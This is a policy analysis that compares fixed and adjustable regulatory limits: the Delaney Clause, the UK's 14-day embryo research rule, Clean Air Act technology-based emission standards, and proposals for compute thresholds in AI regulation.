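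### The one-in-a-million exception

In August 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although it had found that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. It argued that the law does not concern itself with trifles, and that it could therefore exempt any additive with a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million. A panel of government scientists had estimated the dyes' risks using cautious assumptions. The last column below shows those estimates applied to 240 million people, roughly the American population at the time.

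| | Highest estimated lifetime risk | Cancers if 240 million people used it for life |
|---|---|---|
| Orange No. 17 | 1 in 19 billion | 0.01 |
| Red No. 19 | 1 in 9 million | 27 |
| The FDA's proposed cut-off | 1 in 1 million | 240 |

The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. They noted that eating one peanut every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk if the peanuts contain as much natural mould toxin as the FDA allows. But they ruled that the statute allowed no exception. For every other hazard, Congress had told the FDA to weigh several factors, such as how much of a colouring people would consume. For cancer, it had barred the FDA from approving any dye that causes the disease in people or animals. A House committee had also considered and rejected letting scientists approve minute amounts of a carcinogen.

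The D.C. Circuit reached this conclusion "with some reluctance", partly because the clause could make people less safe. A company that cannot use a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk may switch to one that doesn't cause cancer but has a one-in-10-million risk of killing people in some other way. The judges told the FDA to take such problems to Congress, as Flemming had promised in 1960 the agency would.

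### Pesticides and the 1996 replacement

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced the same problem on a larger scale. The clause exempted pesticide residues on raw crops but could cover residues in processed food, so a pesticide could be legal on a fresh tomato and illegal in tomato paste. In October 1988 the EPA announced that it would tolerate residues in processed food if the cancer risk was negligible. It applied this policy to four pesticides that it had approved before there was evidence that they caused cancer. In 1992 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled in *Les v. Reilly* that the EPA had violated the clause.

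This ruling affected far more people than the one about dyes. In California alone, growers used benomyl, one of the four pesticides, on about 40 crops that went into processed foods (Los Angeles Times, 1992). A spokesman for the California Farm Bureau thought farmers could probably replace the four, but said they were nervous about which pesticides would be next. The ruling could also affect fresh produce, because under another EPA policy, described by GAO, a pesticide that could not be approved for processed food also lost its approval for the raw crop.

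Four years later, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which removed pesticide residues from the clause's scope and set one standard for raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's combined exposure. Although weaker in some ways, the new standard could be stricter than an exception that judged each crop separately, because the EPA now has to consider the total risk. If a pesticide added a cancer risk of 0.5 in a million through each of 40 crops, such an exception would allow all 40 uses, even though the combined risk would be 20 in a million.

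The wording was also familiar, because the FDA had long interpreted the general requirement that additives be "safe" to mean a reasonable certainty of no harm, according to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (Regulation, 1985). Congress had in effect moved pesticides from the special rule for carcinogens to the kind of test used for everything else.

### Red No. 3

The clause still applies to other food additives and to colourings, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* points out. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines. It said it was acting "as a matter of law", in response to a 2022 petition from advocacy groups. Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug companies until January 2028.

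High doses of Red No. 3 cause cancer in male rats by raising the level of a thyroid hormone. Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Red No. 3 Authorizations to Be Revoked* (2025) summarises why the FDA thinks this does not happen in people. Rats are much more sensitive to the hormone, and human studies have not shown that the dye affects it. Researchers also found no cancer in female rats, or in mice, gerbils or dogs of either sex. In 1960 Flemming could say that scientists had no basis for telling a dangerous dose from a harmless one. The FDA now had a biological explanation for the rat tumours but could not take it into account.

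The case also shows that an absolute rule still depends on an agency to enforce it. When the court decided *Public Citizen v. Young*, the FDA was already reviewing tests of Red No. 3, but it did not ban the dye from food until more than 37 years later.

### Why Congress might want a rigid rule

The best defence of the clause is that it protects a regulator from pressure. Merrill, who was the FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s, describes how the agency came to approve the two dyes in 1986. A congressional committee found that FDA staff and the agency's head were at first unwilling to use the argument about trifling risks, and that the White House budget office seems to have played a significant part in changing their minds. The Justice Department later reportedly insisted that the FDA withdraw its statements that the dyes "induce cancer".

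If an agency can approve a carcinogen whenever it considers the risk small enough, companies and politicians have a reason to lobby it. Estimates of small risks depend on assumptions about doses and exposure, so a determined lobbyist can usually find one to dispute. Under the clause, an FDA official can reply that the law leaves no choice. Merrill also shows that the FDA's exception would have left the clause with no effect on any additive. An additive with more than an insignificant risk already failed the general safety test, and the exception would have exempted additives with an insignificant risk from the clause.

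But the clause takes only the last decision away from FDA officials. They still decide which animal tests to trust, which growths count as tumours and whether a result is statistically significant. Merrill thought they had probably been more willing to find that a new additive caused cancer than that a familiar one did. Pressure can move to those earlier judgments, as the Justice Department's demand suggests.

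The defence is stronger for colourings than for most things in food. Delaney told Congress that they had no value except "eye appeal". If banning a harmless dye deprives consumers of only a shade of lipstick, Congress can reasonably accept some needless bans in return for a rule that is hard to weaken. That trade is much worse when the ban covers a pesticide that protects dozens of crops. Congress seems to have settled on roughly this distinction, although farmers' political influence probably mattered as much as the merits.

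### Fourteen days

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing laboratory research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that stage three layers of cells form, each with its own function, as BioNews' *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* explains. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, also appears. An embryo rarely splits into twins after this stage, so some people see it as the point at which an individual begins.

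Warnock wanted a number because inspectors could check it. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". She accepted that the committee could have chosen a slightly different number, but denied that it had drawn 14 "out of a hat".

Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which requires research to stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The day count is an easily checked proxy for the streak, and if an embryo develops the streak early, research must stop before day 14. The limit was also part of a political bargain, because it made voting for research easier. Veitch reported at the time, in *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo*, that ministers had offered members of Parliament a choice between research under strict limits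 and what amounted to a complete ban.

Scientists gave up very little in return, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for close to 14 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, found in a discussion report that for more than 25 years there had been "no scientific prospect" of doing so.

### The limit comes within reach

In 2016 two research teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days and ended the experiments before the 14-day limit. They published in *Nature* and *Nature Cell Biology*. In the same year, British scientists began to push for a 28-day limit, according to BioEdge's *UK scientists to push for 28-day limit on cultivation of embryos*.

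In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped the ban on growing human embryos past 14 days from its guidelines, which many laboratories follow, but it didn't propose a new limit. According to Bristows' *Human embryo research*, the society called for meaningful public engagement to inform any change in the rules. The guidelines could not override national laws, so British researchers still had to stop at 14 days. The Health Council of the Netherlands has since supported a 28-day limit.

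In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA (Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority), recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Supporters hope that studying the third and fourth weeks of development will help explain miscarriage and birth defects. The fertility charity PET says that the present limit discourages even projects that would finish just before day 14, because researchers find it harder to get permission and funding for them.

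In December 2026 the Nuffield Council went slightly further and recommended 30 days, after a review that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Norah Fogarty of King's College London welcomed the proposal because it would let researchers observe the stages at which some congenital conditions arise. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute supported it provided the research has robust review and oversight. The limit in the 1990 act is still 14 days, and only Parliament can change it.

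### Embryo models

During this debate, researchers found another way to study the same stages of development, by growing stem cells into structures that resemble embryos, without using an egg or sperm. The legislators of 1990 did not foresee these models. The act limits what scientists may do with embryos, so a structure that only resembles one can fall outside it.

Extending the 14-day limit to the models would not work well either. An embryo's age is counted from fertilisation, but a model is never fertilised, and researchers can start one at a later stage of development. After eight days in a dish, a model might look like a two-week-old embryo. A limit based on the primitive streak would fit better, but researchers could build a model that develops heart or nerve tissue without a streak.

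The Nuffield Council has proposed a separate law for stem-cell-based embryo models, according to PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*. It would ban transferring a model into the womb of a woman or an animal, and developing models that can feel pain or have awareness, if that ever becomes possible. These limits should last longer than one based on days because they depend on what people do with a model and what it can experience. However, testing for awareness is harder than counting days, and researchers are still debating which features matter. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presents an ethical framework that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed.

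### Reasoned learning or a limit without a principle

The Delaney Clause became stricter without anyone deciding that it should, and companies that wanted relief had to persuade Congress. A compute threshold becomes less strict as algorithms improve. The 14-day limit stayed as strict as it was in 1990, but scientists asked to extend it as soon as they could use the extra days.

Reopening the question is arguably a reasonable response to new knowledge. Warnock's committee had to weigh respect for the embryo against the benefits of research. In 1984, research on a three-week-old embryo had no practical benefits because no one could do it. Scientists probably can now, so a committee weighing the same considerations could reach a different answer. Surveys and public dialogues since 2017 also suggest that many British people are open to a change.

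Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, draws the opposite conclusion in her response to the Nuffield Council's report. She doubts the rule was ever a moral constraint and suggests it may only have signalled to the public that some things were forbidden, even though scientists could not do them anyway. She points out that the people promising medical benefits would gain most directly from a longer limit, and that scientists' early promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated.

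The disagreement depends on what the limit was for. If an embryo gains a new moral status at about 14 days, the usefulness of older embryos is no reason to move the line, and no discovery since 1990 has changed when the primitive streak appears. When the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced its review, it said that the fundamental ethical considerations "may be largely unchanged". If the limit was a compromise that let research go ahead with public consent, a new compromise can replace it. Warnock's remarks and the choice that ministers gave Parliament fit the compromise account better.

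Smajdor is therefore probably right that 14 days was a pragmatic choice, but a pragmatic limit can still constrain people. The 2016 teams stopped before day 14 despite strong scientific reasons to continue, and ten years of lobbying have not yet changed the law. Anthropic, by contrast, could decide on its own to drop its commitment to pause, before that commitment had ever forced it to stop.

The next limit could also go out of date, because supporters chose 28 or 30 days largely for what researchers could learn by then. If scientists can later grow embryos for 40 days and expect to learn something useful from it, the same argument will support extending the limit again. Parliament could guard against this by stating in the law which features of a 30-day embryo justify stopping there. Anyone who wanted a later limit would then have to explain why those features no longer matter.

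## Pollution limits set by the best available technology

The Delaney Clause and the 14-day rule are absolute limits that only legislators can change. The US Congress took a different approach to new factories and power plants in the Clean Air Act of 1970. It left their emission limits out of the statute and told the EPA to base them on the best equipment available. When equipment improves, the EPA can tighten a limit without a new law.

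Under the U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*, each limit must reflect the "best system of emission reduction" that the EPA finds has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. Courts let the agency rely on technology it can fairly project for the future, as long as the projection isn't speculative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Key Historical Court Decisions Shaping EPA's Program Under the Clean Air Act*.

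An EPA notice in the Federal Register (2011) explains how the agency sets a pollution limit. The EPA looks at which control systems exist and how much pollution they remove in practice, then weighs their costs and energy use. The result is usually a number, and the EPA generally can't tell companies which equipment to use to meet it. Companies therefore face a fixed limit, but the EPA has to use judgment whenever it sets or changes that limit.

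### Three versions of "best"

The act has several tests of this kind. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, describes the three that matter most for new plants:

| Test | Where it applies | Who applies it, and when | When cost can justify a weaker limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New source performance standard | Nationwide | The EPA, for a whole industry at once | When the EPA weighs cost in setting the limit |
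| Best available control technology | Areas that meet national air quality standards | Usually a state, for each permit | When the stricter option is economically infeasible |
| Lowest achievable emission rate | Areas that fail those standards | Usually a state, for each permit | Only when the plant could not operate at all |

Suppose the best equipment in use anywhere removes 98% of a pollutant, a cheaper model removes 95%, and the national standard sets a minimum of 90%. To get a permit under the second test, a company must start with the 98% equipment and show that it is infeasible before proposing the 95% model. Under the third test, the company must remove 98% unless the cost would keep the plant from running.

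The two permit tests can become stricter with every new plant, whereas the national standard stays the same until the EPA revises it. But permits also give officials more room for judgment. Until 1987, a state with high unemployment could reject stricter equipment because it would reduce employment. The EPA then made a large change by memorandum, telling applicants to begin with the most stringent option.

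### Sulphur dioxide from new coal plants

In 1971 the EPA limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million BTU (British thermal units) of heat from their fuel. A plant could meet this limit by burning coal with little sulphur or by installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas. Only three commercial scrubbers were operating at American power plants that year. Utilities sued, arguing that scrubbers were not adequately demonstrated. According to Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, the EPA then expanded its research programme to prove that scrubbers worked, partly because it feared losing in court.

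Congress told the EPA in 1977 to require a percentage reduction as well. The EPA's 1979 rule required a new plant either to remove 90% of its sulphur dioxide and stay within the old limit, or to remove at least 70% and emit less than 0.6 pounds per million BTU. The table applies both rules to three kinds of coal, in the same units.

| Sulphur dioxide from the untreated coal | Removal needed, 1971 | Emissions, 1971 | Removal needed, 1979 | Emissions, 1979 |
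|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | None | 0.7 | 70% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.2 | About 80% | 0.6 |
| 8 | 85% | 1.2 | 90% | 0.8 |

After 1979, a new plant that burned the cleanest of these coals without a scrubber would break the law by emitting 0.7 pounds, while one that burned the dirtiest with a scrubber would emit 0.8 pounds and comply. Popp explains that the percentage requirement was meant to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal. A legislature can thus have reasons unrelated to pollution for influencing which technology counts as best.

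### What the rules did for scrubbers

Inventors responded strongly to the national limits. Taylor and colleagues found that before 1970 inventors filed no more than four successful American patent applications a year for sulphur dioxide controls, even though the government had been funding research since 1955. After 1970 the annual number never fell below 76. New and anticipated laws explained 39% of the year-to-year variation in these filings, while public research spending explained 4%.

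Scrubbers also became much cheaper. Over about 20 years, the capital cost of a system that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from a standard plant fell by half. Operating costs fell by 17% each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled.

Popp found less improvement in how much pollution the scrubbers removed. Of the scrubbers installed under the 1979 rule, 44% were rated at exactly 90% removal and only 17% were rated higher. Patents from before 1990 had lowered operating costs but had almost no effect on removal, even when Popp allowed 17 years for their effect to peak.

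In 1990 Congress replaced the 90% requirement with tradable permits for each ton of sulphur dioxide. A utility that removed more could now sell its spare permits, and 73% of the scrubbers installed in the 1990s removed at least 95%. Popp estimates that a typical year's patents from that decade raised removal efficiency by about 1.6%. Some of the difference probably arose because utilities could switch to low-sulphur coal under the permit system, so those that still chose scrubbers were more likely to want deep cuts.

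Taylor and colleagues give the older rules more credit, because the best scrubbers had reached 95% removal by 1989. Both accounts can be right if manufacturers could build better scrubbers but utilities had no reason to buy them. The EPA could have given utilities a reason by tightening its standard, but it did not require 95% removal at new coal plants until 2006, and even then it let plants meet a limit based on electricity output instead.

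### Old plants

The national standards applied only to new plants and to old ones that had major changes. Congress feared that fitting controls to existing plants would cost too much, so it left those plants mostly to state plans. This gave utilities a reason to keep old plants running. Taylor and colleagues report that utilities bought fewer scrubbers than expected after 1979 partly because they relied on existing plants. Some utilities also modified their old plants and bet that the EPA would not enforce the rule on major changes. Slower growth in electricity demand must have reduced construction too, so it is hard to say how much the exemption for existing plants delayed the adoption of scrubbers.

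Even a short delay can cancel the benefit of a stricter limit. Suppose an old plant emits 5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million BTU. If its owner replaces it today with a plant that emits 1.2, total emissions over 30 years of steady operation are 36 units (1.2 × 30). If a stricter limit of 0.6 makes the owner wait five years, the total is 40 (5 × 5, plus 0.6 × 25). In this example, the stricter limit increases pollution if it delays replacement by more than about four years.

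Congress eventually extended limits to the old plants through the permit system. From 2000, about 2,500 existing generating units had to meet a combined limit based on 1.2 pounds, the rate the EPA had set for each new plant 29 years earlier.

The European Union covers existing plants directly. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, the European Commission collects data from plants, consults governments, industry and environmental groups, and publishes reference documents on the best available techniques for each industry. The binding conclusions of these documents give a range of emission levels, and national authorities must update permits and make sure existing plants comply within four years. The authorities can allow weaker limits if a plant's location or design would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit.

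The Commission aims to review each document every eight years. Plants then have four years to comply, so a plant could lawfully operate under conclusions that were almost 12 years old. The wait has sometimes been longer. The Commission adopted a reference document for large power plants in 2006 and published new conclusions in August 2017, which existing plants had to meet by August 2021.

### The cost of showing that more is possible

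A utility that proves it can remove 97% of a pollutant at reasonable cost gives regulators evidence for requiring 97%. The utility gains nothing under the existing limit and may have to buy better equipment for its next plant. Popp points out that this "ratchet effect" could discourage innovation, but does not test whether it did. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards creates a similar problem, since a company that reveals a cheap improvement may raise expectations for all companies, including itself.

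Scrubber manufacturers had the opposite incentive, because a stricter limit could increase their sales. The number of American suppliers grew from one to 16 during the 1970s. Taylor and colleagues suggest reviewing standards perhaps every five years, so that inventors can expect them to tighten. Such reviews should work best when independent suppliers develop the equipment and can profit from proving that it works. Regulated companies that develop their own controls have much more reason to keep quiet about what works.

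### Late reviews

The Clean Air Act at first let the EPA revise its standards for new plants "from time to time". According to amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law, Congress began requiring a review at least every four years in 1977. It later lengthened the interval to eight years.

By October 2011 the EPA had issued more than 70 of these standards but had issued or revised only 17 in the previous eight years. Many of the others had last changed in October 2000, when the EPA made editorial and technical corrections. The standard for nitric acid plants dated from 1971, and its last change, a minor one, was in 1989. The EPA had not broken the law in every case, since it may skip a review if available information shows that a standard still works well. In the Federal Register notice, the agency proposed criteria for deciding which reviews to skip.

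The record is clearer for hazardous air pollutants, which a separate part of the act covers. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022) found overdue reviews for 93 of 169 industrial categories. Of these 93, 42 were at least five years late, and the EPA had not started work on 65. Between 2015 and November 2021, the EPA completed first risk reviews for 55 categories, all but one under a court order or a court-approved settlement.

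EPA staff blamed the workload, lawsuits, limited resources and competing priorities. Reviewing 169 categories every eight years means finishing about 21 a year, and a first review takes between 34 and 74 months. About 50 full-time staff handled the reviews and related work. The deadlines still helped because outsiders could enforce them in court. The EU's AI Act has no comparable deadline for the European Commission to review the Act's compute threshold.

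### Feasible limits and acceptable harm

A limit based on the best available equipment can still leave people exposed to serious danger. Congress therefore added a second step for hazardous pollutants from large plants. The EPA first sets limits at least as strict as the level achieved by the best-performing 12% of plants in an industry, or by the best five plants in a small industry. Within eight years, it must assess the remaining health risk.

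For substances that cause cancer, the EPA looks at the risk to the most exposed person. It generally takes no further action if that risk is one in a million or less, the same level that the FDA tried to use for cosmetic dyes. Between one and 100 in a million, it considers cost and feasibility. At 100 in a million or above, it generally considers the risk too high and requires further cuts.

Suppose the best equipment removes 90% of a carcinogen. Near one factory, it reduces the highest cancer risk from 2,000 in a million to 200, which is still twice the level the EPA generally accepts. Near another, it reduces the risk from 5 in a million to 0.5. Both factories meet the same equipment-based limit, but only the first still poses a serious risk. If the EPA is years late with the second step, people near the first factory stay exposed to that risk even though the factory complies with the law.

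### Standards based on health

The Clean Air Act also bases some standards on the harm pollution causes. The EPA limits the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air without considering whether meeting the limits is affordable or technically feasible. It must review these limits against the scientific evidence every five years. If researchers find that a concentration below the current limit causes illness, the EPA has grounds to tighten the limit even if pollution-control technology hasn't improved.

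These reviews have been slow as well. The EPA set its first health standard for sulphur dioxide in 1971 and did not replace it until 2010, when it adopted an hourly limit of 75 parts per billion to protect people from short bursts of pollution.

Standards based on harm also need evidence that may not exist. The EPA considered a joint standard to protect lakes and streams from sulphur and nitrogen pollution, but was too uncertain to judge whether it would give the right degree of protection (EPA, 2011). The agency planned five years of fieldwork to inform the next review. AI companies have a similar difficulty measuring how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

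The act combines the two approaches by using air quality to decide which equipment test applies. A company building where the air fails a health standard must meet the lowest achievable emission rate, while one building where the air is cleaner has more room to argue about cost. Regulators can therefore use technology-based limits to start reducing pollution before scientists agree on a safe level, and use health standards to identify where those limits aren't enough.

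### The 2026 repeal

In 2024, under President Biden, the EPA decided that carbon capture was ready for wide use at power plants. Its rule required new gas plants that run most of the time, and coal plants that would stay open for many years, to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide by 2032, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EPA Kills 90% Carbon Capture Rule; Green Light for M-U Gas Power* (2026). Congress did not change the test, but on 14 September 2026, under President Trump, the EPA repealed most of the rule, saying that the technology was "not available at the scale and pace required" (EPA, 2026). It estimated savings of up to $310 billion.

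There was a real technical disagreement, since very few power plants had captured carbon on a large scale. But scrubbers were also rare in 1971, and they became cheaper and more reliable after the EPA set limits that created a market for them. Carbon capture might have improved in the same way, or it might have improved too slowly and led utilities to close plants. SEJ's *Trump's Power Plant Air Rule Revives Old Carbon Capture Dispute* (2026) predicts that the government will have to criticise in court a technology it has promoted elsewhere.

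On the same day, the EPA proposed repealing all its remaining greenhouse gas standards for power plants. It mainly argues that Congress never gave it the authority to regulate these emissions to address global climate change, and that better equipment would not give it that authority. CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026) reports that the rule could prevent future administrations from regulating these emissions. Opponents were expected to sue immediately.

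Congress could leave the EPA less discretion by using a formula based on the average performance of the best 12% of plants, as it did for hazardous pollutants. The EPA can't easily claim that equipment is unavailable if those plants already use it. But such a formula would do little to spread a new technology. If 5 of 500 power plants captured 90% of their carbon dioxide and the rest captured none, the average for the best 60 plants would be only 7.5%.

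## Proposals for compute thresholds that adjust

The EPA must review many of its pollution limits on a schedule and often misses the date. Compute thresholds go out of date much faster. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its 10^25 threshold. The Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. Researchers have proposed thresholds that would adjust by formula, and other designs that would make the exact number matter less.

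### A fixed distance from the largest run

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, studied thresholds that move with the largest training run. In one version, a regulator identifies the existing model trained with the most compute every three months. For the next three months, the rules cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much.

A threshold that adjusts is attractive because it keeps the workload steady. To estimate that workload, Kumar and Manning projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1× a year. They assumed developers would spend 40% of it on training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

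| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25, all models so far | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Over 10^26, all models so far | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| At least a tenth of the largest run, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The contrast looks larger than it is because the first two rows are running totals and the last is not. If only new models are counted, the median forecast for 2028 is 48 models above 10^25 and 15 above the relative threshold.

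The forecast has held up reasonably well where anyone can check it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models over 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out, which fits the forecast for the end of that year. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count for 2026, but Bertuzzi's "tens of models" is at least consistent with the 32 new ones that the medians imply for the year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected about 30 models over 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. The largest runs may be growing more slowly than expected. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was two models over 10^27 by the end of 2026, but the largest publicly known run is still Grok 4, at about half that. However, their interval included zero, and companies may have larger undisclosed runs.

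A relative threshold can jump when one company trains an unusually large model. Before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 operations. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest model's compute would have been 5.0 × 10^24, and Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.4 × 10^25, was well above the old threshold but below the new one. xAI's decision to train a larger model could have relieved Anthropic of its duties for similar models from the next quarter on.

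The largest model is also not always the best. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes the disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. An Epoch AI analyst believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that pattern, roughly ten times what it took. If the threshold were relative, a huge but mediocre model would raise it for better models.

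One way around this is to measure how far a system's performance is behind the best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. But the range of scores this covers depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI's capability index has recently risen by 14 points a year at the frontier, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At the first rate, the rule would cover systems up to 14 points below the best score, and at the second, only up to 6. Brundage and colleagues accept that a slowdown could leave very few systems covered. They also note that a specialised model can be dangerous and still score badly on general tests.

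### Correcting for efficiency

Legislators could also define the threshold in effective compute, the measure Anthropic once used for its safety buffer:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference year

A law might set its threshold at 10^25 training operations at 2026 efficiency, and an agency would publish how much training efficiency had improved each year, much as statisticians publish an inflation index. The number of operations needed to reach the threshold would then fall as methods improved. Developers could still work out before training whether the law covered them, which they cannot do with a capability test.

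The difficulty is agreeing on the index. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations and a company trains a model with 5 × 10^23 operations two years after the reference date. If efficiency has improved 3× a year, the model's effective compute is 4.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If it has improved 10× a year, the effective compute is 5 × 10^25, five times the threshold. Both rates are within the range of current estimates, so a company with money at stake could easily find an expert to dispute the official figure.

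An industry-wide index would also underestimate the efficiency of the developer with the best unpublished methods, which may be the one regulators most want to find. Regulators could estimate each developer's efficiency separately, but only by testing its models and working backwards from the scores, in which case they might as well use the scores directly. A more workable version would use a figure near the low end, such as 3×. The threshold would then fall too slowly, but for tracking a particular ability, that is still better than a threshold that doesn't fall at all.

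### A filter before the test

Under a two-stage rule, crossing the compute threshold triggers only closer scrutiny, and any heavier duties depend on tests of the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes extra scrutiny and model evaluations above a "risky threshold" of compute. To make companies take part, it also suggests letting them accumulate the newest AI chips only if they join the scheme.

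*From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the basic reason for a second stage. Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk, since a capable model may be well guarded or have few dangerous uses. Testing removes the need to infer capability from compute, but risk must still be inferred from capability.

The first stage could require little staff time. If an official needs two weeks to check whether a model needs full testing, the 48 new models that Kumar and Manning's medians imply for 2028 would take 96 weeks of work, about what two full-time staff do in a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which technically knowledgeable regulators can grant exemptions quickly. In the EU, by contrast, the heavier duties apply while the Commission considers a provider's objections.

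However, under a two-stage rule, nobody tests a model that stays below the compute filter. ESM3, a biology model, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because of the kind of data it takes in and produces. A two-stage rule needs a similar power to cover models that may pose serious risks despite falling below the filter. It also needs conclusive tests, but Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that officials will often still be unsure after the second stage.

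### Rules for companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would base the rules on the company. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. They expect this to cover perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. They compare this approach to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly.

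Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that many risks don't come from any single finished model. A company can mishandle a valuable algorithmic secret, or an employee can sabotage an internal safety system. Dangerous properties may also first appear during training, when they are hardest to assess, so a rule that applies only after a property has been measured could take effect too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to help governments learn about such risks before everyone agrees on what they are, and governments can ask a company that is already covered about all its work. They would still allow some requirements for individual models.

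A spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which the revenue tests in American state laws do not. But a fixed spending threshold also goes out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have excluded Anthropic in 2023. A company that spends $63 million today would reach that threshold in two years if its spending grew at Anthropic's recent rate of 4× a year. Legislators would have to raise the figure regularly to keep the rule limited to the largest developers.

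The more serious gap in company-based rules is that they can miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that frontier systems currently cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but followers can reproduce them for much less. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best model with downloadable weights was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. A company-based rule gives the government early knowledge of what the leading companies can do, but it does little about others who can do the same by the following year.

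### Duties at run time

A training threshold doesn't count the compute used to run a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) points out that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. None of the thresholds Ansari reviewed imposes a duty based on that extra compute.

Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at run time. Major providers already run the underlying technology for 15 of them commercially. This rating reflects whether the technology exists more than whether it would withstand someone determined to defeat it. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Someone who retrains a model can remove the safeguards built into it, although a provider's external controls may still work. A second assessor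 rated seven of the mechanisms, giving the same rating as Ansari on five and differing by one point on the other two.

A run-time threshold would also need a unit. By the usual approximation of two operations per parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1-405B takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. A hundred attempts at a hard problem, each 100,000 tokens long, take about 8 × 10^18. If the law counted a service's total use, a chatbot giving a billion short answers a day would pass 10^25 operations in under two weeks, even if every answer were harmless. A limit on each task would do much better at separating short answers from long efforts on a single problem, but the provider would have to monitor what individual customers were doing. Ansari notes that this intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. There would also be no provider to monitor people who run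 a downloaded model on their own computers.

Such a threshold would also go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×. A given amount of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Treaty ceilings that fall

A draft international agreement that MIRI researchers proposed in 2025 would use compute to prohibit training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares its numbers with those of other treaty proposals:

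| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not set |
| Miotti | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

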